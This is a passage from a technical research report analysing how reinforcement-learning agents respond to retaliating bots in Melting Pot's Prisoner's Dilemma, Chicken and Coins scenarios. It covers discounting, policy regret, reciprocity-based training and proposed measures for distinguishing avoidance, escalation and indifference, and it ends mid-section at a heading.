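Player 1 therefore gains by cooperating more only if r₂ is greater than c/b. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players with c/b at one half, each repeatedly adjusting its strategy in the direction that raised its own payoff fastest. When all the players adjusted at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When the rates varied widely, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, because the slow learners were still reciprocating strongly by the time forgiveness had collapsed. Melting Pot's baseline agents look more like the uniform population, since all five in a run share an algorithm and a learning rate, but five neural networks may well behave differently from 2,500 pairs of probabilities.

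With Melting Pot's payoffs, the threshold rises as both agents cooperate more. An agent that cooperates at a fixed rate needs reciprocity of 1/4 from its partner when both almost always defect, and 2/3 when both almost always cooperate. Mild reciprocity can therefore be enough to start cooperation but too weak to complete it.

A single retaliator among the five would not be enough either. Suppose one of an agent's four possible partners plays tit-for-tat and the other three always defect. The agent usually defects too, and it can't tell its partners apart. If it cooperates once, it loses 1 point whoever the partner is. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, it cooperates in their next encounter, and the agent, defecting again, gains 4 points. Averaged over the four partners, that gain is 1 point, so the agent breaks even, or loses if it discounts the future at all.

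An agent can also learn to cooperate without ever meeting retaliation. Agapiou and colleagues trained "prosocial" versions of their agents that shared rewards, so an agent that harmed its partner lowered its own training reward. In Stag Hunt, two selfish learners may learn to hunt stag because it gives them both more reward. Such agents would not provoke even a bot that retaliates at the first defection, though they had never learned that defection brings retaliation.

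Melting Pot's rules exclude only the test bots from training, so developers can train agents with their own retaliating partners, such as tit-for-tat or grim-trigger bots.

### How far ahead a trained agent looks

Training with retaliators will teach restraint only if the agent gives enough weight to later losses. All the baseline agents in Melting Pot 2.0 discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. If encounters are n steps apart, the discount per encounter is

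$$\delta = 0.99^{\,n}$$

In the two-player games, n is about 20, so δ is 0.82. In Arena, where players leave the map for 50 steps after each encounter, n is 65 to 70 and δ is between 0.49 and 0.52. The table compares the 2 points an agent gains by provoking a hair-trigger bot with the discounted points it then loses. It assumes that players make pure choices and that the agent plays its best reply after the provocation.

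| Setting | δ | Gain | Loss in Prisoner's Dilemma | Loss in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 0.82 | 2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Arena, every bot retaliates at once | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Arena, only the wronged bot retaliates | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In Repeated, the loss from retaliation is several times the gain from provoking the bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and more than twice the gain in Chicken. In Arena, the loss is as large as the gain only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and only if all seven bots retaliate immediately. Retaliation takes several encounters per player to spread, so the real loss would be smaller. An agent that maximized its discounted reward in Arena would therefore provoke the bots even if it understood them perfectly.

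The test score doesn't discount later rewards, so if retaliation spreads in the Arena version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent could do what its training rewarded and still fail the scenario. A training discount of 0.999 per step would raise δ in Arena to about 0.93, enough to deter defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if only the wronged bot retaliated.

Timed punishment in Coins still outweighs the gain from provocation after discounting. At about 14 new coins per 100 steps, the agent loses 7 points to the harsh bot's punishment, or about 4.4 after discounting, compared with the 1 point it gained from the mismatched coin.

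Whether retaliation deters an agent also depends on how often encounters occur. Against a hair-trigger bot, δ falls below the Prisoner's Dilemma threshold when encounters are more than 69 steps apart, and below the Chicken threshold when they are more than 40 steps apart. Agapiou and colleagues note that less trained agents take longer to interact, so even the two-player games may be too slow for retaliation to deter an agent early in training, when habits are forming.

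Another limit is that the baseline agents learned from sequences of 100 steps, which hold about five encounters in Repeated and one or two in Arena. An estimate of future reward covers what happens after each sequence ends. The agents can still learn about a long punishment through that estimate, but they get no direct training signal to remember an offence for more than 100 steps.

### What practice with a hair-trigger bot would teach

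Suppose developers add a hair-trigger partner to training in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A new agent can't yet tell whether the bot has turned, so assume it defects with the same probability d in every encounter. Its expected discounted total is

$$V(d) = \frac{3 + 2d + \dfrac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,d^2}{1 - \delta(1-d)}$$

The d² term comes from the time after the trigger, when the agent earns a point only if it defects. An agent that learns by small adjustments will move d in whichever direction raises V. When δ is 0.82, V is lowest when d is about 0.56. An agent that starts below that value moves towards full cooperation, worth 16.7 points, and one that starts above it moves towards constant defection, worth 9.6.

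With δ at 0.5, the lowest point moves to 0.41, so an agent that starts by defecting half the time ends up always defecting. If encounters are 100 steps apart, every starting point leads to defection. An untrained agent with long gaps between encounters could therefore learn to defect against a partner it would have learned to cooperate with if they had met as often as a trained agent would. By the time its encounters become more frequent, it may already defect too often to learn to cooperate.

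The trap disappears once the agent can tell whether the bot has started retaliating. The agent can then learn to defect on a partner that collects red items and cooperate with one that collects green. Whenever δ is above 1/2, each reduction in its early defections then raises its total reward, however often it made them at first. The agent notices retaliation too late to save the current episode, but being able to notice it makes avoiding provocation much easier to learn over many episodes.

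### Learners trained with reciprocating partners

Researchers have studied reinforcement learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma since at least 1996, when Sandholm and Crites published *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They considered Q-learning well suited to repeated games against an unknown opponent. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action without a model of the environment. Their learners could base their choices on the players' previous moves. An agent with no record of those moves can't connect its partner's defection with its own earlier defection.

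Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, replaced the scripted partner with a learned one. They trained selfish agents, called innovators, alongside "imitators" that received an extra reward for treating the innovator as it had treated them:

$$r_{\text{int}} = -\left(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}}\right)^2$$

N stands for a player's "niceness". One version for Coins is the negative of a running count of mismatched coins, with older ones counting less. In the other version, a network learns how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's expected reward.

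With either version, a pair in Coins earned more in total than two selfish learners, and a larger share of the coins went to the player of the matching colour. Cooperation still fell short of the near-perfect level that Lerer and Peysakhovich reached with a bot that switched between ready-made cooperative and defecting policies. Eccles and colleagues suggested that a partner with such policies can reciprocate more precisely and forcefully.

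They also found that the imitator had to respond within the episode. A partner that copied the innovator's general policy over many episodes produced no cooperation, because the innovator never saw its own behaviour change its partner's. In five-player games, the innovators went back to free-riding when training continued without the reciprocators, so their restraint depended on continued exposure to reciprocity. A Melting Pot test freezes an agent's weights, so the agent would keep such a habit even with a harmless partner. Good behaviour in the test therefore needn't mean that the agent has stopped pursuing its own reward.

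Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed a partner that keeps accounts. For each action, their "Reciprocator" estimates how far the action moved the other player's expected return from what that player could otherwise have expected. It adds up the partner's influence on itself, subtracts its own influence on the partner, and keeps the result as a balance B. At every step it receives an extra reward of

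$$B_{t-1} \times (\text{its current influence on the partner})$$

If the Reciprocator has suffered more harm from its partner than it has returned, B is negative, and the Reciprocator earns reward by harming the partner. Each act of retaliation moves B back towards zero, which limits the punishment. Unlike Melting Pot's scripts, this method doesn't require a list of acts that count as defection, so the Reciprocator could also punish a partner that destroys items or withholds help.

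Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators led purely selfish learners into mutually beneficial behaviour in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins while both sides were still learning. But Reciprocators observe the full state of the game, every action and every player's reward, which Melting Pot's players do not. So they would be easier to use as training partners that are given special access to the simulator than as focal agents.

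Arena poses a harder learning problem because a player the agent never wronged may punish it for an offence against another. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, studied a related case in which players retaliate based on reputation. In their game, a donor decides how much to give a recipient, who then sends a signal about the donor that later partners can see. A single learner joined a population that followed fixed social norms.

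Four standard methods, all of which learn from sampled rewards, ended up giving the same response regardless of the partner's reputation in every setting that called for a varied one. The new method fits a model of the other players to public observations and uses it to calculate how each action will affect later rewards through those players. It reached 99% of the return under full cooperation. Melting Pot's grim-trigger scenarios are easier because an agent can avoid provoking the bots by always cooperating. An agent that must also defend itself against exploiters needs to vary its response, which the standard methods failed to learn.

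### The price of finding out

To adapt within an episode, an agent needs evidence about its current partner. It can tell a hair-trigger bot from a harmless cooperator only by defecting, and if the bot is a grim trigger, the agent learns this too late to use it. The agent also can't carry what it learned into the next episode.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a perfectly adaptive agent gains nothing from this discovery, because after its first defection, its best reply to either partner is to keep defecting. It therefore scores the same as an agent that always defects. In Chicken, switching to dove limits the damage from the provocation without preventing it.

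Researchers in online learning, which studies repeated decisions under minimal assumptions about the environment, have a precise way to describe this loss. The usual yardstick is regret, the gap between what a player earned and what the best fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts, because a different action would have drawn different moves. They proposed policy regret, which allows for the reaction. If u_t is the player's reward in round t, given all its actions so far, the two measures are

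$$\text{Regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

$$\text{Policy regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a,\dots,a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Applied to 50 encounters with a hair-trigger bot in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they rank the agents very differently.

| Agent's play | Points | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates throughout | 150 | 100 | 0 |
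| Defects throughout | 54 | 0 | 96 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 5 | 49 | 145 |

The constant defector has no ordinary regret, since defecting was the best response to every move the bot made. It has 96 points of policy regret because its first defection caused 49 of the bot's moves. An algorithm that minimized ordinary regret would learn to defect and would look successful by that measure.

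Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every reactive opponent. Their proof uses an opponent that works like a grim trigger. The trigger is any one action that the learner has a nonzero probability p of choosing in round 1. If the learner chooses it then, the opponent imposes the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the learner does. The expected loss over T rounds grows in proportion to pT, whereas a learner that always chose another action would have lost nothing.

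The opponent in the proof could punish cooperation instead of defection, so no opening move is safe against every possible partner. Cooperating first is a good opening in Melting Pot's two-player Prisoner's Dilemma because of the bots its designers chose to include. Some permanently punish defection, but none permanently punishes cooperation. An agent can't learn this during an episode without risking permanent punishment, so it needs to have a suitable expectation before the episode starts.

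Self-play may be a poor way for an agent to learn to avoid provocation. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs opponents against which low regret and low policy regret are incompatible, then proves that the two are compatible when both players use "stable" learning algorithms with low regret. An algorithm is stable if its strategy barely changes when a few of the opponent's recent moves do. Two such learners can settle into mutual defection with little regret of either kind, because neither would respond quickly to an offer of cooperation. A grim-trigger bot isn't stable, since one defection changes everything it does afterwards. An agent used only to partners that change gradually would have had no reason to prepare for such a sudden change.

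### Partners that forget

An agent can do much better against an opponent whose behaviour depends only on the agent's last m actions. Arora and colleagues showed that the agent can then keep its policy regret low by repeating each action for a batch of more than m rounds and judging it by the average result. Earlier actions affect only the first m rounds of a batch, so a long batch mostly reflects how the opponent responds to the current action.

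Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous encounter, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma a batch of two encounters is still too short for cooperation to come out ahead. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 5 and then 1, an average of 3, while one that switches back earns 0 and then 3, an average of 1.5, so defection looks better. With batches of four, cooperation does better even right after a switch, averaging 2.25 against 2 for defection. Fifty encounters would fit 12 such batches. However, the guarantee improves slowly. For a choice among a few fixed actions, the bound on policy regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/3) over T rounds, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

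de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, had already built an algorithm on the same idea. It chooses among complete strategies, follows the chosen one for a stretch of rounds that grows each time it returns to it, and counts only the rewards that the strategy actually earned. Against tit-for-tat, with "always cooperate" and "always defect" to choose from, the algorithm learns to cooperate. Standard regret-minimizing algorithms defect in almost every round.

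The guarantee requires a "flexible" opponent, meaning that a strategy's long-run average payoff against it doesn't depend on what happened before the player adopted that strategy. Tit-for-tat meets this condition, but a grim trigger doesn't, because constant cooperation earns 3 points per encounter if the player has never defected and nothing if it has.

In a later paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, de Farias and Megiddo accepted that in some environments every non-trivial learner must make "fatal mistakes". They therefore redefined a strategy's value as the long-run average it can secure from any history, however bad. Against a hair-trigger bot in the Prisoner's Dilemma, "always cooperate" then has a value of 0 and "always defect" has a value of 1, so an agent that provokes the bot and defects for the rest of the episode has done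 as well as the theory requires. This standard is fair for a learner that starts with no knowledge, but it is too lenient for a Melting Pot agent, which has had half a million episodes to form expectations about strangers.

### Inferring a partner's strategy in context

Training can make an agent better at adapting. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose networks process the full history of an episode, including past rewards. Each episode was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. The agents played half of their episodes against another learner and half against a fixed opponent defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

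Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with one another, under both a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and a new one that plans with a learned model of the game. They learned to defect against one another instead if either the fixed opponents were removed or the agents were told at the start whom they were facing, so that they no longer had to infer it. Each result comes from ten runs with different random seeds.

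Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to a chain of effects, which they reproduced one at a time with their new algorithm. An agent trained only against the random opponents learned to identify each one during the episode and switch to the best reply, which made it exploitable. When the researchers froze this agent and trained a newcomer against it, the newcomer learned extortion, which means getting the partner to cooperate more while keeping the larger share of the points. When they trained two extortionists against each other, the agents pushed each other towards cooperation, first within episodes and later through changes to their weights.

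Retaliation, or something close to it, can emerge from ordinary learning if the training partners are varied enough. Training with varied partners is a more promising source of retaliators than having five copies of one algorithm play among themselves. However, the agents had an easier task than Melting Pot's because they saw every choice and reward directly. A focal agent in Melting Pot has to infer its partner's choice from images and sometimes gets no reward signal as an input.

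The random opponents also gave them very little experience of permanent punishment. Five probabilities can describe a grim trigger, which cooperates only at the start and after mutual cooperation. If the five numbers are independent and uniform, the chance that all of them fall within 0.1 of a grim trigger's is 1 in 100,000. Most opponents in such a pool will eventually forgive a test defection, so an agent can learn that probing strangers loses it little. Probing would then work well against a tit-for-tat bot but badly against a hair-trigger one. Developers could correct this by adding grim triggers to the pool, enough of them that an agent loses more by probing than it gains from the harmless partners it discovers.

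## How to tell avoidance, escalation and indifference apart

Melting Pot's main score can't separate these responses, because two agents can treat a bot very differently and earn almost the same number of points. Suppose each agent has 50 encounters with a hair-trigger bot in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and every choice is either full cooperation or full defection. One agent defects throughout and earns 54 points. The other earns 53 by cooperating 16 times, defecting once by mistake, and then cooperating in the remaining 33 encounters while the bot defects.

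### What the bot's points add

The bot earns 49 points from the constant defector and 213 from the agent that slipped, so its return separates the two at once. Leibo and colleagues proposed this figure, the background per-capita return, as a secondary measure, on the grounds that harm to the bots may indicate how an agent would affect people. With N players, of whom m are focal agents, it is

$$\bar{R}_{\text{background}} = \frac{1}{N-m}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-c_i)\,R_i$$

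where c_i is again 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a bot.

Trivedi and colleagues used it to examine the top 12 teams in the NeurIPS 2023 contest, and found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low ones. They concluded that scoring teams on several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial strategies better than the single score did. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also inferred stronger cooperative abilities in some lower-scoring entries.

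A high background return isn't always a good sign. The bot earns 213 points, more than the 150 it would get with an agent that always cooperates, because it exploits its partner in 33 encounters.

Even together, the agent's and the bot's returns may not show whether the agent ended the conflict, which is clear only from the order of its choices. Against a tit-for-tat bot, an agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 125 points over 50 encounters, and so does the bot. If an agent instead defects in the first 13 encounters and cooperates in the rest, both again earn 125. The agent gets 5 points from its first defection, 12 from mutual defection, 0 from its first cooperation, when the bot still defects, and 108 from 36 rounds of mutual cooperation. The alternating agent provoked the bot 25 times and never settled down, while the other agent ended the conflict for good.

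### Getting the choices out of an episode

Google DeepMind's public repository includes a library for evaluating saved agents and a notebook of results from Melting Pot 2.0. Its description doesn't list the fields in those results, so researchers would need to check whether the results include anything more detailed than episode returns. If not, researchers will have to rerun the agents and record each step.

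Telling these responses apart takes little data, as the two-player port described in *The Matrix* shows. At every step, the port reports the agent's inventory and whether the agent is ready to fire, and firing the beam is a separate action. The agent's inventory just before an encounter gives its weight on "defect". A researcher can then use that weight, the reward and the payoff formula to calculate the bot's weight, even without the port's record of interaction inventories. The starting items rule out pure choices, so every encounter in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a nonzero reward, which makes encounters easy to find.

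The bot's current goal can't be observed directly from any of these measures. Researchers who can modify the bot should log that goal too, to learn exactly when retaliation starts. Otherwise they have to infer the goal from the items the bot brings to later encounters.

For most of the measures below, a choice counts as a defection if its weight on "defect" is above one half. The weights themselves are also worth keeping, since a player with one red item and a player with five both count as defectors.

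### Five measures

**Time to first provocation.** Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, a framework for testing language models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, record the first round in which a player defects. If it never does, they enter the number of rounds plus one. That works for matches of equal length, but Melting Pot's episodes end at random, so an episode without a provocation shows only that the agent held out until the end. A fairer summary is a rate:

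$$d_{\text{before}} = \frac{\text{episodes with a provocation}}{\text{encounters up to and including the first provocation, or to the end}}$$

with both counts summed over all episodes.

**Change after the sanction.** The next step is to compare this rate with the agent's defection rate after the bot retaliates. With a hair-trigger bot, the encounters before the provoking one contain no defections by definition. Counting only those encounters makes an agent that defects at random 10% of the time seem to react to the sanction by going from 0% to 10%. Including the provoking encounter but averaging the rates of separate episodes gives too much weight to episodes with an early trigger. The average comes to about 26%, so the same agent seems to have become more restrained. The pooled formula gives the correct 10%.

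The count after the sanction should also start at the first encounter in which the agent can know about the sanction. If the agent defects in encounter 10, the bot retaliates in encounter 11. An agent that hasn't watched the bot collect items learns of the retaliation only from its reward in encounter 11, so it can first respond in encounter 12.

**Conditional defection rates.** An encounter has four possible outcomes, written here with the agent's choice first, so DC means that the agent defected on a cooperating bot. For each outcome xy, the rate is

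$$d_{xy} = \Pr(\text{agent defects next} \mid \text{last outcome was } xy)$$

Jung and colleagues use the equivalent cooperation rates. Their "conditional cooperation drop" is how much less often an agent cooperates after CD than after CC, which equals d_CD − d_CC. Of the two instruction-tuned models they tested, one scored +0.14 and the other −0.28, meaning that the second cooperated more after being exploited. The average, −0.07, is close to zero because the two scores partly cancel, so it hides how each model responded to being exploited.

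Another benchmark of language models, *CoopEval* (2026), breaks down each model's actions by what its co-player did in the previous round. With tit-for-tat bots, pooling these results across agents can mislead, because the bot's previous choice depends on the agent's earlier behavior. Suppose half the agents in a sample always cooperate, half always defect, and each has 50 encounters with a tit-for-tat bot. The pooled defection rate is 2% after the bot cooperated and 100% after it defected, so the agents appear to reciprocate even though none of them responds to the bot. This mistake is easy to make in Melting Pot because each test episode of the two-player game draws its focal agent from the five that trained together. Researchers should calculate the rates separately for each agent and for each of the four combinations of the two players' previous choices.

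There may be no data for some of the rates. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) scores language models on traits such as being "nice" when they play against partners that cooperate at random. It leaves some traits undefined when the partner's probability of cooperating is extreme. With a hair-trigger bot, DC can occur only once per episode, so even the 80 episodes per scenario in the NeurIPS contest would estimate d_DC only to within about 11 percentage points. With tit-for-tat bots, all four outcomes can occur many times.

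The **repair rate** is the share of provoked retaliations after which the agent cooperates in both of its next two informed choices. An agent that cooperates at random with probability c will do this in c² of cases, or 81% if c is 0.9, so only the excess over c² suggests an attempt to make peace. Attempts with a grim-trigger bot should also count, although they can't succeed.

**Harm at a cost to oneself.** Let q be the bot's weight on "defect", p the agent's, and p* the weight that would have earned the agent the most with the same number of items. Then

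$$\text{cost} = r_{\text{agent}}(p^*,q) - r_{\text{agent}}(p,q), \qquad \text{harm} = r_{\text{bot}}(p^*,q) - r_{\text{bot}}(p,q)$$

and harm counts only if the cost is positive. In Chicken, an agent that adds five red items to its starting pair and meets a bot with the same inventory gives up about 1 point and takes 3.2 from the bot. The measure can't be positive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in Stag Hunt a positive value probably reflects distrust. It should therefore be read as escalation only in Chicken, and only after a sanction that the agent provoked.

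### The pattern behind each response

The table lists the three responses and two other patterns that can pass for avoidance.

| Pattern | What the agent does | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Provokes a forgiving bot less after a sanction | Defects more if its first defection goes unpunished |
| Escalation | Does costly harm in Chicken after a sanction | Plays hawk less against a bot that was a hawk from the start |
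| Indifference | Makes the same choices whatever the bot did last | d_CC = d_CD and d_DC = d_DD |
| Submission | Rarely provokes any bot | Keeps cooperating with bots that exploit it |
| Missed opportunity | Rarely provokes any bot | Would defect if it recognised a harmless partner |

An agent is indifferent if, with its own last choice held fixed, the bot's last choice doesn't change how often the agent cooperates. The four rates can still differ, because an agent that alternates by habit defects after its own cooperation and cooperates after its own defection, whatever the bot did.

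A submissive agent seems ideal until it meets a partner that defects first, a pattern Jung and colleagues call "passive compliance". In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, this agent earns nothing in 50 encounters with a constant defector, while an agent that cooperates once and then copies its partner earns 49 points.

An agent that misses an opportunity is harder to identify, because it does nothing. Agapiou and colleagues built a control for this into the Territory games. In scenario 2 of *Inside Out* and *Rooms*, most players are focal agents and a single bot stands still, leaving its share of the walls free to take. In scenario 3, one focal agent plays with bots that all stand still. If a population does well in scenario 2 and badly in scenario 3, the designers conclude that its peaceful behaviour in scenario 2 was probably a failure to respond to the unclaimed walls rather than restraint.

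The eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar pair of scenarios. Scenario 1 puts one unconditional cooperator among seven focal agents, and scenario 0 puts one focal agent among seven cooperators. The designers think scenario 0 is fairly obvious to the agent, because the green items run out. An agent that exploits the bots in scenario 0 but not the one in scenario 1 may not have recognised that bot as a cooperator.

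Researchers can test more directly whether a language model recognizes an opportunity to exploit its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that plays 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a fixed opponent. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the study measures the probability the model assigns to facing an unconditional cooperator and its probability of defecting. If the first probability is high and the second stays low, the model has recognized the opportunity but not taken it. If the first never rises, the model hasn't recognized it. A comparable check on a Melting Pot agent would be to train a small classifier to predict the partner's type from the agent's recurrent memory. Success would show that the memory contains this information, though not that the agent uses it.

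### Controls inside the suite

The best evidence comes from running the same agent with bots that differ in one respect. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the partner nearly always cooperates in scenario 1, nearly always defects in scenario 2, and in scenario 7 cooperates for a while, then switches to defecting without provocation.

Scenario 1 shows what the agent does when nobody punishes its first defection. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects in 10% of encounters until its first defection, and in 10% afterwards if the bot is tit-for-tat. A before-and-after comparison finds no change and suggests indifference. But suppose that in scenario 1, where the first defection goes unpunished, the same agent moves to defecting 90% of the time. Retaliation then had a large effect, because it stopped the agent from going on to exploit its partner. The quantity to report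 is

$$\text{effect of retaliation} = d_{\text{after}}(\text{scenario 5}) - d_{\text{after}}(\text{scenario 1})$$

which is −80 percentage points in this example. Scenario 5, with its tit-for-tat bot, is the better comparison here because the grim-trigger bot in scenario 3 makes further defection the best reply.

The agent's time to first defection can be used to check the comparison. It should be the same in both scenarios, because a harmless bot and a retaliating one should look the same to the agent until it defects. If the times differ, the bots probably differ in some incidental way, such as how many items they collect, and that may also explain the difference in later behaviour.

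An agent can't recognise a hair-trigger bot before defecting for the first time, so comparing scenarios can't show whether it holds back because of the threat of retaliation or because it is generally cooperative. To find out, developers would have to compare two versions of the agent, one trained with retaliating partners and one without.

In Chicken, an agent that plays hawk after triggering a bot may just play hawk against everyone. Scenario 2 provides a baseline for escalation because its bots play hawk from the start. If the agent mostly plays dove with them, it can evidently make the best reply to a hawk, so playing hawk after a sanction needs some other explanation.

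Scenario 7 helps show whether the agent treats punishment as a consequence of its own acts. The bot's switch to defection looks like retaliation, but the agent did nothing to cause it. An agent that makes this connection should try to make peace after a defection it provoked and defend itself after one it didn't. If it responds the same way in both cases, it may be reacting only to what the bot is doing now.

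For this test, researchers should leave out episodes in which the agent had already defected before the switch in scenario 7, because such an agent could reasonably believe that it was being punished. They should also compare only the agent's first informed choice after the bot's first defection. After that, the tit-for-tat bot resumes cooperating if the agent cooperates and the bot in scenario 7 doesn't, so later differences in the agent's behavior could come from the bots. If the agent's first choice differs between the scenarios, that is good evidence that it takes the cause of the defection into account. If the choice is the same in both, that is weak evidence that it doesn't, since an agent that has given up on its partner will defect in either scenario.

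### Who struck first

A count of defections is of little use unless it separates attacks from replies. One way to separate them is to divide the record into conflicts and attribute each conflict to the player who defected first. A conflict is an unbroken run of encounters in each of which at least one player defects. If both players defect in the first encounter, the conflict is attributed to neither.

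Counting defections is most misleading with the noisy tit-for-tat bot. Suppose the bot defects by mistake in 10% of the encounters where it should cooperate, and the agent plays strict tit-for-tat. The agent will defect roughly 30 times in 50 encounters without starting a conflict. By a simple count, it looks far more aggressive than an agent that attacks a peaceful bot ten times.

Researchers know the bot's script, so they can tell noise from retaliation better than the agent can. A tit-for-tat bot's defection is noise if it follows cooperation by the agent, and retaliation if it follows defection. When the agent held a mix of items, the distinction depends on the script's threshold for counting that mix as defection. The agent doesn't know the script, so it may mistake noise for an attack.

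Retaliation can spread in Arena, so assigning blame requires a record of every encounter between players, not only the agent's own. The cautious measure is to count a provocation against the agent only if it defected against a bot that had been cooperating until then.

When retaliation spreads, some of the sanctions the agent suffers come from bots it has exploited and others from bots it has never met. If it responds to both kinds in the same way, it probably isn't keeping track of what it did to whom.

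### Could the agent see what was happening?

An agent that never notices retaliation will look indifferent, or even aggressive in Chicken. The two fixed partners in that game provide a simple test of perception. With agent's weight p and bot's weight q on hawk, the agent earns 3 + 2p − q − 4pq. If the bots in scenarios 1 and 2 commit equally strongly, to dove and to hawk, and the agent plays the same p in both, its average over the two scenarios is

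$$\tfrac12\big[(3+2p-q-4pq) + (3+2p-(1-q)-4p(1-q))\big] = 2.5$$

An agent that can't tell its partners apart averages 2.5 points per encounter for every value of p. An agent that plays hawk with the dove and dove with the hawk averages 3.5 with pure choices, or about 3.0 if both players collect five items. An average reliably above 2.5 therefore shows that the agent can detect its partner's choice and act on it. An average of 2.5 is ambiguous, because an agent that can detect its partner's choice but always plays dove would also get 2.5.

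### Clumsiness and shortages

Agents also provoke bots when they have poor control over what they pick up. In Coins, the extreme case is a random player, which takes its partner's coins without intending harm. According to Agapiou and colleagues, it does so badly that every trained agent gets a high normalised score by comparison, although none of them learned to cooperate.

In the matrix games, the number of red items an agent collects and who fires the beam help distinguish clumsiness from intent. An agent that picks up five red items, approaches the bot and fires has almost certainly learned to defect. A single red item in an encounter that the bot started is much weaker evidence. Researchers should report defections in encounters the agent started separately from the rest.

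The mix of coins a player collects also depends on which coins the bot leaves. Suppose a player in Coins takes every coin it can, whatever the bot does, and wins half of the coins that both want. While the bot cooperates by taking only its own colour, a third of the player's coins are in the bot's colour. The share rises to a half when the bot retaliates by taking both colours, because the player then loses some coins in its own colour. It reaches two thirds during a spiteful phase, when the bot takes only the player's colour. This rise looks like escalation, although the player's policy hasn't changed. Counting the coins in the bot's colour that the player takes per 100 steps avoids the problem when the bot takes both colours, but not during spite, when the bot leaves more of its own coins for the player.

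Shortages can also make indifference look like avoidance. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the winning team's hand-written policy for the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent using this policy heads for red items, takes green ones only if it sees no red, and approaches the nearest available player once it has at least two of one colour. The policy doesn't depend on how other players have behaved. But bots collect red items when they start retaliating, so the agent may find none and pick up green ones instead. If we compared its choices before and after the retaliation, it would then seem to have backed down.

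The team's code is public, so others can use the policy to test the measures. If a measure shows this agent responding to retaliation, the measure is detecting the supply of items. A better measure would compare the agent's choices only when it could see both colours.

### Accidents

A grim trigger strategy punishes mistakes and betrayals alike. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) makes this point about games where players can revise their planned actions until a deadline, and finds that limited retaliation does better when players sometimes err.

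When a language model plays, a recorded defection may come from a parsing failure rather than the model's choice. The simulations in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) have a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each of four fixed policies, one of them tit-for-tat. If the program can't read the model's answer after one retry, it records a defection. At a failure rate of 1% per round, this would set off a hair-trigger bot (one that retaliates after a single defection) in about 10% of ten-round games and 39% of 50-round games. Studies of retaliation should log these failures separately and repeat the analysis without the affected games.

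Comparing the hair-trigger and two-strikes scenarios can show whether accidents alone could explain a Melting Pot agent's defections. If the agent errs independently at a constant rate, the share of episodes in which it sets off the hair-trigger bot determines the share in which it sets off the two-strikes bot. For example, an agent that sets off the hair-trigger bot in 64% of episodes with 50 encounters each should set off the two-strikes bot in 26%. If it sets off the two-strikes bot in 60% instead, its defections are clustered, as they would be if it defected again after a first defection went unpunished. The 26% prediction only holds if the bots fire and collect in much the same way in both scenarios.

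### Partners that look alike

In Arena, an agent may recognize retaliation and still direct its response at the wrong player. The players in Arena's Prisoner's Dilemma probably don't all look the same, but telling them apart was still a problem in the contest, and one team wrote that distinguishing focal agents from bots was the main difficulty in this game.

Researchers can check whether an agent recognises individual bots by sorting its choices by its history with the partner it is about to meet. If it does, it will treat a bot it has exploited differently from one it hasn't, whereas an agent that can't tell bots apart will respond only to its recent experience of the whole group. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) has a suitable measure for the second case. It compares language models with people by estimating the probability that an agent cooperates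 given its own previous action and the level of cooperation among its neighbours. In Arena, the agent's last few partners could replace the neighbours.

If the group's recent behaviour predicts the agent's choices and the individual partner's history doesn't improve the prediction, the agent may defect on a bot that has always cooperated with it. This will look like an unprovoked attack in the log, but the agent may have been responding to another player.

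## What reinforcement-learning agents have done when the bots retaliated

Nearly all the published results for reinforcement-learning agents in these scenarios are returns. Some returns are good evidence that an agent provoked the bots, but they rarely show what it did next. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that trained on their own reward seem to have provoked retaliators freely. Most of the agents that did not provoke them had been trained or programmed to cooperate with everyone.

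### The 2021 baselines

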